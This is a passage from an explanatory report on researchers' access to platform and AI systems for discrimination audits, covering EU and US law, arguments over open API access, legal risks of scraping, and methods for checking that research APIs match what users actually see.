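The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, and Article 40(7) mentions APIs as a way to deliver it, but no paragraph clearly lets a researcher submit new inputs to a platform's algorithm. In the audit that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed, a platform calculates relevance scores for an advertisement and a list of users that the auditor supplies. Under the Act, LinkedIn might have to hand over scores it had stored for real advertisements. If a researcher asked for scores for an invented one, LinkedIn could reply that the data did not exist, which the 2025 regulation accepts as a possible reason for refusing. No requests have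 been approved, so regulators have not had to decide whether a platform must create data for an audit.

A law can give outside testers the right to query a system directly. In 2020 Washington State passed a law on government use of facial recognition. It makes agencies require their suppliers to offer an API, or another technical means, for "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. Suppliers do not have to reveal proprietary data or increase the risk of cyberattacks. A tester could use this access to run an audit like *Gender Shades* on a product that police use. The law covers only facial recognition that state and local agencies deploy, but the same requirement could apply to other systems, such as hiring software that a city buys.

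Anyone who pays can usually query a commercial language model through an API, within the company's terms, but outside testers have no general right to see its training data or records of how it treats real users. This is why many audits have tested language models with invented CVs, but few have examined the decisions employers make using these models.

The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine could change this for one product. A vetted researcher who found in a test that ChatGPT gave men and women different career advice could ask for records showing whether the same happened in real conversations. Access may depend largely on how the Commission treats conversations that involve no web search, because OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover requests for advice about a CV or a salary.

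## Should access be unrestricted?

With unrestricted access, anyone could query a company's AI system or download its data through an API, without approval, a quota or a fee. No major law grants this much access, but each argument for it is also an argument against a particular restriction.

### The case for open access

Companies that control access can withhold bad results. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias. Official testers can miss problems too. NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and Raji and colleagues say it started doing so only after *Gender Shades*. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST already had the software but hadn't checked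 for these differences, and giving more people access makes it more likely that someone will check for such problems.

Vetting reduces the number of people who can request access, and nobody appears to have passed it yet under the Digital Services Act. The AI Now Institute (2023), an American research group critical of the technology industry, warns that narrow definitions of "researcher" can exclude investigative journalists and civil society groups. It adds that companies can block a study by calling it too burdensome, or demand to review a paper before publication and claim that its findings are trade secrets.

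Quotas make small groups especially hard to study. Suppose a researcher needs records of 390 people from a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of a platform's users, and cannot search for them directly. The researcher must collect about 78,000 records, which takes 78 days under a quota of 1,000 a day. Under the same quota, a researcher comparing men and women could collect 390 records of each in about a day.

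Auditors also cannot always know in advance what to request. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who once worked on transparency reports at Google, told a US Senate subcommittee that finding the right questions takes repeated attempts (*Statement of Daphne Keller*, 2022). A tester who finds that a job advertisement reached few women might next need the advertisers' bids, and then an older version of the algorithm. If each request needs a new application, a simple investigation could take years.

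These are good arguments for letting people query a system and collect public data, but much weaker arguments for giving strangers private records.

### Users' privacy

The best-known misuse of a platform's API involved an academic. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz exposed the data of up to 87 million people, by Facebook's own estimate. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Withholding friends' data would have prevented this, whereas checking Kogan's university affiliation would not. A system that let researchers analyse records without copying them might also have prevented it.

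Keller told the senators that they could not have both the best possible research and the best possible privacy. For example, to find out whether a platform wrongly removes more posts by one ethnic group than by others, a researcher has to read the removed posts. Some may be private and contain breastfeeding photographs or discuss a named person's cancer. If outsiders cannot read them, only the platform can check whether it removed them by mistake.

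Removing names from data is often not enough to protect people's privacy. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney identified the health records of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data, and other researchers later identified Netflix customers from their viewing histories. Differential privacy can prevent this, but the noise it adds distorts results most for small groups, which are often the ones an auditor wants to study.

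Supporters of access reply that platforms already use these records for their own research. Keller takes this argument seriously, but points out that people who gave their data to a platform had expectations about who would see it and how well it would be protected. An outside research team may have weaker security.

European regulators have not settled how to strike this balance. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, adopted final guidance on the Digital Services Act (DSA). That guidance, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), has no section on researchers' access. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) says it will deal with the subject separately. Meanwhile, researchers who want personal data must show the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, that they comply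 with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The GDPR gives scientific researchers some flexibility, such as permission to keep data for longer. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026) would reserve this flexibility for "genuinely scientific" work, assessed using six factors. Meta (2026) objects that factors such as peer review and publication are not in the EU's legal definition of research, and that overlapping rules could discourage platforms from providing access. Meta has its own research teams and would benefit from a broad definition, but it is right that platforms need to know how the two laws fit together.

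The draft would also make it hard to study ethnicity. If no EU or national law permits a study to use such sensitive data, researchers can ask each person for explicit consent or, in some cases, use data that people have clearly made public themselves. Asking thousands of users would be slow, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Journalists can rely on separate exemptions, which vary between countries.

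### Trade secrets, misuse and cost

Companies fear that rivals would use open access to copy their systems. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed how easy this can be when an API returns exact probabilities. A common type of scoring model, logistic regression, uses this formula:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The API returns the probability p, the x values describe an applicant, and b and the w values are the model's secret numbers. Each query gives the rival one equation. A model with 20 features has 21 secret numbers, so the rival can work them all out with 21 well-chosen queries.

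Large language models have billions of such numbers, so nobody can copy them this way, though a rival can train another model to imitate their answers. A company could make copying harder by returning only decisions, but this could also slow audits, because auditors often need fewer queries when they can see raw scores. Keller argues that trade secrets should not necessarily prevent disclosure to researchers with strong duties of confidentiality. But academics often take jobs in the industry they have studied, so those duties would have to outlast the project.

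Keller considers people gaming the system one of the most important risks. With unlimited queries, a fraudster could resubmit versions of a scam advertisement until one got past the platform's filter. Auditors testing for discrimination rarely need to publish details that would help a fraudster, so delaying or editing their reports can deal with part of this problem, but it doesn't stop fraudsters who run the queries themselves.

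Cost matters most for smaller companies. Facebook reported spending about $3.7 billion on safety and security in 2019, almost as much as Snap's revenue of $4.1 billion in 2021. Keller therefore suggests that regulators try out new duties on the largest platforms first. Free, unlimited queries would create another cost, because anyone could claim to be a tester and use a commercial product without paying.

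A generous cap would be better than no limit. Gao and colleagues' hiring audit needed 48,048 answers from each model, two for each of 24,024 pairs of applicants. A cap of 50,000 free queries per system would have been enough for that audit, but a cap of 1,000 would have made it impossible.

### State access to citizens' data

An API built for researchers could also help the police. Keller warned the Senate that a law meant to curb platforms' power could let the state use them to collect information about citizens, bypassing the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A researcher who found evidence of a crime might report it. Even public posts become easier to monitor once a platform has to organize them for researchers. Keller says an LGBTQ teenager cautiously exploring communities on Reddit should not have to expect the government to require a permanent record of every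 word.

This risk is serious for discrimination audits because the data that auditors most want, such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, could do great harm if a hostile government obtained it. Keller proposes that users' records keep their existing legal protections after researchers receive them, and that transparency laws create no new duty to give data to the government. Keller also worries that such laws could push platforms to start collecting data on race. The audit designed by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann avoids this because volunteers state their race to the auditor, not the platform.

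A complete ban on government access would go too far, however, because an equality agency may need the names of rejected applicants so that those people can receive compensation. The agency could start with aggregate counts and ask a court for individual records only if the counts showed a problem.

### Can access replace firmer rules?

The AI Now Institute makes the opposite criticism of audits and data access, arguing that they require companies to follow procedures, such as testing and documentation, when lawmakers could forbid harmful practices outright. Large companies can treat those procedures as a routine expense, while poorly funded researchers and the people harmed by a system have to find the evidence. A system might also pass every test and still be unjust because it should not have been used for the task at all.

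New York City's Local Law 144 supports this criticism because it sets no minimum impact ratio. More data would not stop an employer from using a tool with a poor ratio, but a required minimum or a duty to justify the disparity between groups could.

But lawmakers can mandate both access and limits. The Dutch ruling against Meta applied an existing ban on indirect discrimination to evidence from a campaign group's test advertisements. The test showed that the ban applied, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the ban meant that the test led to more than bad publicity. The AI Now Institute itself calls access to platform data necessary and beneficial, but objects when it replaces other remedies. It contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago, in which officials checked an algorithm against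 a clear legal standard.

### Designs between open and closed

Several designs would open systems further without giving everyone everything:

| Design | Objection it meets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered access: more trusted testers get more data or queries | Copying, misuse and cost | Equal treatment of newcomers and critics |
| Secure room: researchers analyse records but cannot take copies | Leaks of private data and trade secrets | Speed, and the freedom to combine data from different sources |
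| Independent intermediary: a third party approves requests or holds the data | Company control over who gets access | Simplicity, and possibly speed |
| Separate terms for agencies and researchers | State surveillance | Some sharing of evidence between them |

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, cites a proposal for an API with tiers based on trust. A company that decided which testers to trust would have a reason to put its harshest critics in the lowest tier. Basing the tiers on how sensitive the data are would be fairer. Anyone could then query a hiring tool with invented CVs, but only vetted teams could see real applicants' records. Even the lowest tier would be useful, because NTIA notes that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination.

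Regulators and companies both support secure rooms. The EDPB's draft lists them among possible safeguards, and Meta wants recognition for secure environments combined with limits on exporting data and a ban on identifying people. Such a room would probably have stopped Kogan from passing on his data. But someone other than the platform should run it, because a platform that runs the room may be able to see what researchers are investigating before they publish.

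Britain has considered giving that kind of role to an intermediary. MLex's *Platforms to provide researchers with better access to data under UK proposal* (2025) summarises three models from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In one, companies keep the data and researchers apply through a third party. In another, an intermediary vets the requests. In the third, the intermediary stores the data and controls access. This model gives companies the least control, but it creates a large collection of personal data that hackers or the police might want. Ofcom concluded that no single model would meet every need.

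The British law that lets ministers set up such a scheme has a promisingly broad definition of independent research. Its section on *Information for research about online safety matters* includes any research not done on behalf of a regulated service, which could include journalism. But the law covers only online safety, so it would not give researchers access to an ordinary hiring tool. Gardener (2026) writes in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that researchers still faced significant barriers in September 2026.

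The best policy would let anyone query systems that make important decisions about people, up to a generous cap, and require vetting only for access to real people's records. An independent body would vet applicants, who would not need a university post. This would rule out some useful studies of private data, but it would allow most of the name-swapping and dialect tests that have exposed unequal treatment so far.

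### Testing without permission

Many testers scrape web pages, create fake accounts or recruit volunteers instead of asking a company for access, and they risk a lawsuit or a ban. Consumer Reports (2022) found that fear of being sued significantly hinders public interest research in the United States, and blamed laws on hacking, copyright and contracts.

The risk of prosecution for hacking has fallen. The ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime does not bind other judges, but in 2021 the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of the main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for his job. The court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are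 off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see.

The court's ruling should protect a tester who collects what any user can see. But the court did not decide whether contracts, as well as technical barriers such as passwords, can put information off limits. NTIA reported in 2024 that the ruling had not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

A company can also sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data analytics company, had probably not broken the hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. A court might be more sympathetic to a university than to a business, but few academics could afford to defend such a lawsuit.

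Companies can stop a study without going to court. Researchers at New York University had recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their API access to its advertising archive. The company said the extension threatened users' privacy and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The dispute shows why a company should not be the only judge of whether a study endangers privacy.

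A safe harbour would protect testers who follow certain rules. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposed a law to protect researchers and journalists who scrape data, use research accounts or collect data from volunteers, as long as they safeguard users' privacy. The failed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act included a similar protection. As of December 2026, no federal safe harbour for this kind of research appears to have become law.

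More limited efforts have left gaps. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not clearly cover discrimination tests, and a later administration can withdraw it. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI bias from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. The refusal rested partly on the view that the main obstacle was companies' control over researchers' accounts, which an exemption would not change.

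Testers of the largest platforms are better protected in the EU, where the European Commission, in its decision against X, treated a blanket ban on scraping public data as unlawful. In the United States, a safe harbour that only blocked lawsuits would not have saved the New York University project, because Facebook closed the researchers' accounts without suing them. The law would also have to stop companies from closing accounts over good-faith testing. So far, Longpre and colleagues have asked AI companies to promise this voluntarily.

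## How can testers tell whether the API shows the real system?

Even with permission and a generous quota, testers usually depend on an interface run by the company they are testing, so the answers they get may differ from the ones users get. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company makes an unfair system look fair to auditors, but an interface can also give wrong answers by accident. More queries will not expose a consistent error, so testers need a second source that the company does not control.

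### TikTok's figures in 2024

*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes errors in data from TikTok's research API, discovered around the 2024 European Parliament elections. A research team was using the API to collect videos from about 400 political parties. While checking some of the data by hand, the researchers noticed figures that looked wrong, so they used a scraper to copy the figures shown on TikTok's own pages and compared the two sets. The API had greatly undercounted views and shares, and its comment count was the sum of comments and saves.

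TikTok had fixed the view and share counts by July 2024, after the team reported the errors. Darius suspects that an outdated or incorrect database caused them, rather than a deliberate undercount. The errors could still have ruined an audit, because a researcher testing whether TikTok promotes women's videos less than men's would have got a reliable answer only if the API undercounted both by the same proportion.

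Testers can catch some faults in an API without a second source of data to check it against. For example, *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the API returned far fewer videos than the researchers had requested, especially from 2018. But missing videos are harder to detect when nobody knows how many there should be.

The 2025 finding that the API returned nothing for one in eight videos watched by volunteers took much more work. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, began with about 260,000 videos and at first could not retrieve data on 70,239 of them. They sorted these into three groups:

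- About 36 per cent were no longer public, so the API was right to leave them out.
- Another 18 per cent turned up when the researchers repeated their requests in different batches. One deleted video in a batch of 100 could make the API omit public ones as well.
- The remaining 46 per cent, about 32,000 videos, were public but still missing.

Some of the missing videos came from Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes, and many were advertisements. The researchers could not explain why the rest, 21 per cent of the original 70,239, were missing. They now check ten missing videos every day and publish the results, so other researchers can tell whether a problem affects only their own account.

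Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, used two sock puppet accounts instead of volunteers. They stored everything that TikTok and Instagram sent to the browser when each of over 4,000 posts appeared. The research APIs covered only about 75 per cent of the TikTok posts and 50 per cent of the Instagram posts. Most of the Instagram gap is probably because Meta had given full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 per cent of the posts came from smaller accounts. Meta's current threshold of 100 followers would exclude about 2.5 per cent. A tester should therefore read the API's documentation before treating a mismatch as evidence of deception.

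The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025 also covered data quality. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the data was often partial or unreliable.

### Advertisements missing from Meta's archive

Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024) compared platforms' public advertising archives with what users saw. Between December 2023 and January 2024, researchers captured 100 random advertisements on each platform and searched for them in its archive 24 hours later. They found 65 of the advertisements from Facebook, 83 from Instagram, and all 100 from each of LinkedIn, Snapchat and X.

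With a sample of 100, the margin of error for Facebook is about 9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain why a third of the advertisements were missing. Delay might explain some of the missing advertisements, since Google's archive can take up to 72 hours to show one. An auditor using Meta's archive to study job advertisements could not have known whether the missing ones reached a different mix of men and women than the archived ones.

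Earlier researchers had found other problems with the archive. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) notes that Facebook's archive of political advertisements was incomplete because the company often failed to recognise them as political. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), a study of Brazilian elections, found that advertisements appeared in the archive and disappeared from it every day.

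Some concerns are about deliberate concealment. Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal documents, describes efforts by Meta to make scam advertisements harder for regulators to find in the archive. Meta denies misleading anyone and says it also removed the advertisements from its platforms. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a preliminary finding from December 2026 that Meta had failed to protect users from such scams, but the finding does not concern the archive.

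### The two-source audit

When an API and a public page list the same videos, a tester can compare them directly. This is harder with a hiring tool. Its API might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public application form accepts only a CV. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, designed an audit that allows for errors in matching the two:

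1. The auditor sends test cases to the API and calculates the impact ratio from its answers.
2. The auditor collects an independent record of the answers that users get.
3. A matching method predicts, from each user's record, what the API should return. For example, it might infer an applicant's sex from a first name.
4. The auditor counts the mismatches and tests whether errors in the matching method could explain them.

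Testers judge the system's fairness by the impact ratio and the API's accuracy by the mismatch count. A system can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose the auditor makes 127 cross-checks with a matching method that is 94.2 per cent accurate. The error rate, q, is then 5.8 per cent, so even if the API shows the real system, the auditor should expect 127 × 0.058 ≈ 7 mismatches. The chance of at least k mismatches in n checks comes from the binomial distribution:

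P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. The chance of 12 or more mismatches is 6.6 per cent, and the chance of 13 or more is 3.3 per cent. An auditor who wants a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent should therefore raise an alarm only at 13 or more mismatches.

If a tenth of the API's answers differ from those that users get, about 19 of 127 checks should show a mismatch. A mismatch appears when the answers differ and the matching method is right, or when they are the same and the method is wrong, so the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058 = 14.6 per cent.

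| Share of API answers that differ | Expected mismatches | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3% |
| 3% | 10.7 | 28% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |

An audit of this size would usually detect the larger difference but miss the smaller one. A 3 per cent difference could still matter if it mostly affected one group.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, using American census records and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The model's impact ratio for women was 0.24. In the main test, the simulated API gave a different answer for 32 per cent of the women the model had turned down, which raised the apparent ratio to 0.83. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the audit detected the mismatch 70 per cent of the time. This result is not comparable with the table because the 32 per cent is a share of the women turned down, not of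 all answers.

The detection rate ranged from 37 to 80 per cent across four patterns of mismatch. With about 340 cross-checks, it reached 100 per cent in the main test, but the extra checks used up queries that the auditor needed to estimate the impact ratio. The researchers suggest that regulators maintain low-level monitoring and run a larger check when something looks suspicious.

### Calibrating the matching method

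The test works only if the auditor knows how accurate the matching method is. If the auditor believed it was 85.4 per cent accurate instead of 94.2, 19 mismatches would look normal and the audit would miss the problem. A company that supplied the data for measuring accuracy could therefore influence the verdict. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend using outside sources such as censuses and surveys. An auditor could also recruit volunteers who state their sex.

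Overestimating accuracy causes the opposite error. If the method is actually 90 per cent accurate, an API that shows the real system will produce about 13 mismatches on average, and the auditor will raise a false alarm about half the time.

The simulation's method carries this danger because it treats names ending in a, e or i as female and most others as male. The 94.2 per cent figure comes from profiles that used only 20 popular French baby names. Among adult job applicants, the rule would classify men named Pierre or Antoine as women and women named Manon as men.

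Even a well-calibrated test cannot establish intent. TikTok's API would have failed such a test in the spring of 2024, apparently because of a fault that the company then repaired. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore go too far when they label a platform that fails "manipulative" and argue that any discrepancy between two sources that should be identical signals deliberate manipulation. "Inconsistent" would be a fairer label until an investigator has found the cause.

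A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers need to compare sets of answers rather than single ones. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this for 31 commercial APIs serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a statistically different mix of answers from the versions Meta had published. The method works well for open models, but a closed model has no published version for an auditor to compare against.

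### Other safeguards

The two-source audit needs an independent record, and auditors can get one in several ways. Other safeguards examine the company's own records or systems.

| Safeguard | What it can prove | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data donated by users | What some real users received | In use for social media, rare for hiring and credit |
| Scraping | What a public page showed at a particular time | In use, though it can lead to a lawsuit or a ban |
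| Retained logs | What the company recorded about past decisions | Technically simple, but outsiders rarely get access |
| On-site inspection | Which system was handling real cases during the visit | Available to some regulators |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model produced a particular answer | Practical for small models, costly for large ones |

**Donated data** is the most direct evidence of what people experience, but volunteers may not be typical users. It also goes out of date. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts in their study in March 2025, 23 per cent were no longer available, so they prefer to record posts as users see them. Rejected job applicants usually have less to donate, because they see the rejection but not the score. In the EU they can ask the employer for the personal data it holds on them, which may include a score, and pass it to an auditor.

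Scraping lets a tester check whether a particular video or advertisement is public, but a scraper may not collect a representative sample. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared TikTok's research API with Apify, a commercial scraping service, using the same hashtags and keywords. Apify generally returned videos with more views, likes and comments. This comparison alone doesn't show which set is closer to what users see, since the API might omit popular videos or the scraper might favour them.

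**Retained logs** would let an auditor pick past decisions at random, submit the same inputs to the API and compare its outputs with the logged ones. Each log entry would need to include the input, the output and the model version. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but it does not specify that hiring tools must log every input and output. Because the company keeps the logs itself, an auditor should also check a sample against records of decisions donated by applicants.

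**On-site inspection** can reveal facts that no outside test can. Inspectors can trace a real application through the company's computers, check whether the API uses the same model and settings as the real system, and question the engineers. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has the right to enter a very large platform's premises, but researchers and journalists do not.

Inspectors need to examine more than one model. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) explains that a new TikTok video passes through several automated systems, including one that scans it for offensive material and another that decides which users see it. A difference between groups could arise in any of these systems. Inspectors see the system only as it is during their visit, so they need deployment records to find out what was running before.

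*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) recommends secure environments for researchers to protect privacy. These don't replace an inspection, because if the company chooses which records go in, researchers still need an outside source to check that none are missing.

**Cryptographic proof** could show that the audited model is the deployed one without revealing how the model works. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which lets anyone verify that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the given input. If the answers given to auditors and to ordinary users all carry valid proofs for the same fingerprint, they came from the same model.

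A zero-knowledge proof takes a manageable amount of computation for a small credit-scoring model but a lot for a large language model. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs.

A faster alternative is secure hardware, where a chip signs a statement of exactly what software it is running. Apple has used this approach since 2024 for some AI requests, which its devices send only to servers running software listed in a public log. The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker.

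Both methods cover only the part of the system that the proof or signed statement describes. If a hiring tool filters applications before the model scores them, a proof about the model will not reveal that the filter rejects more women.
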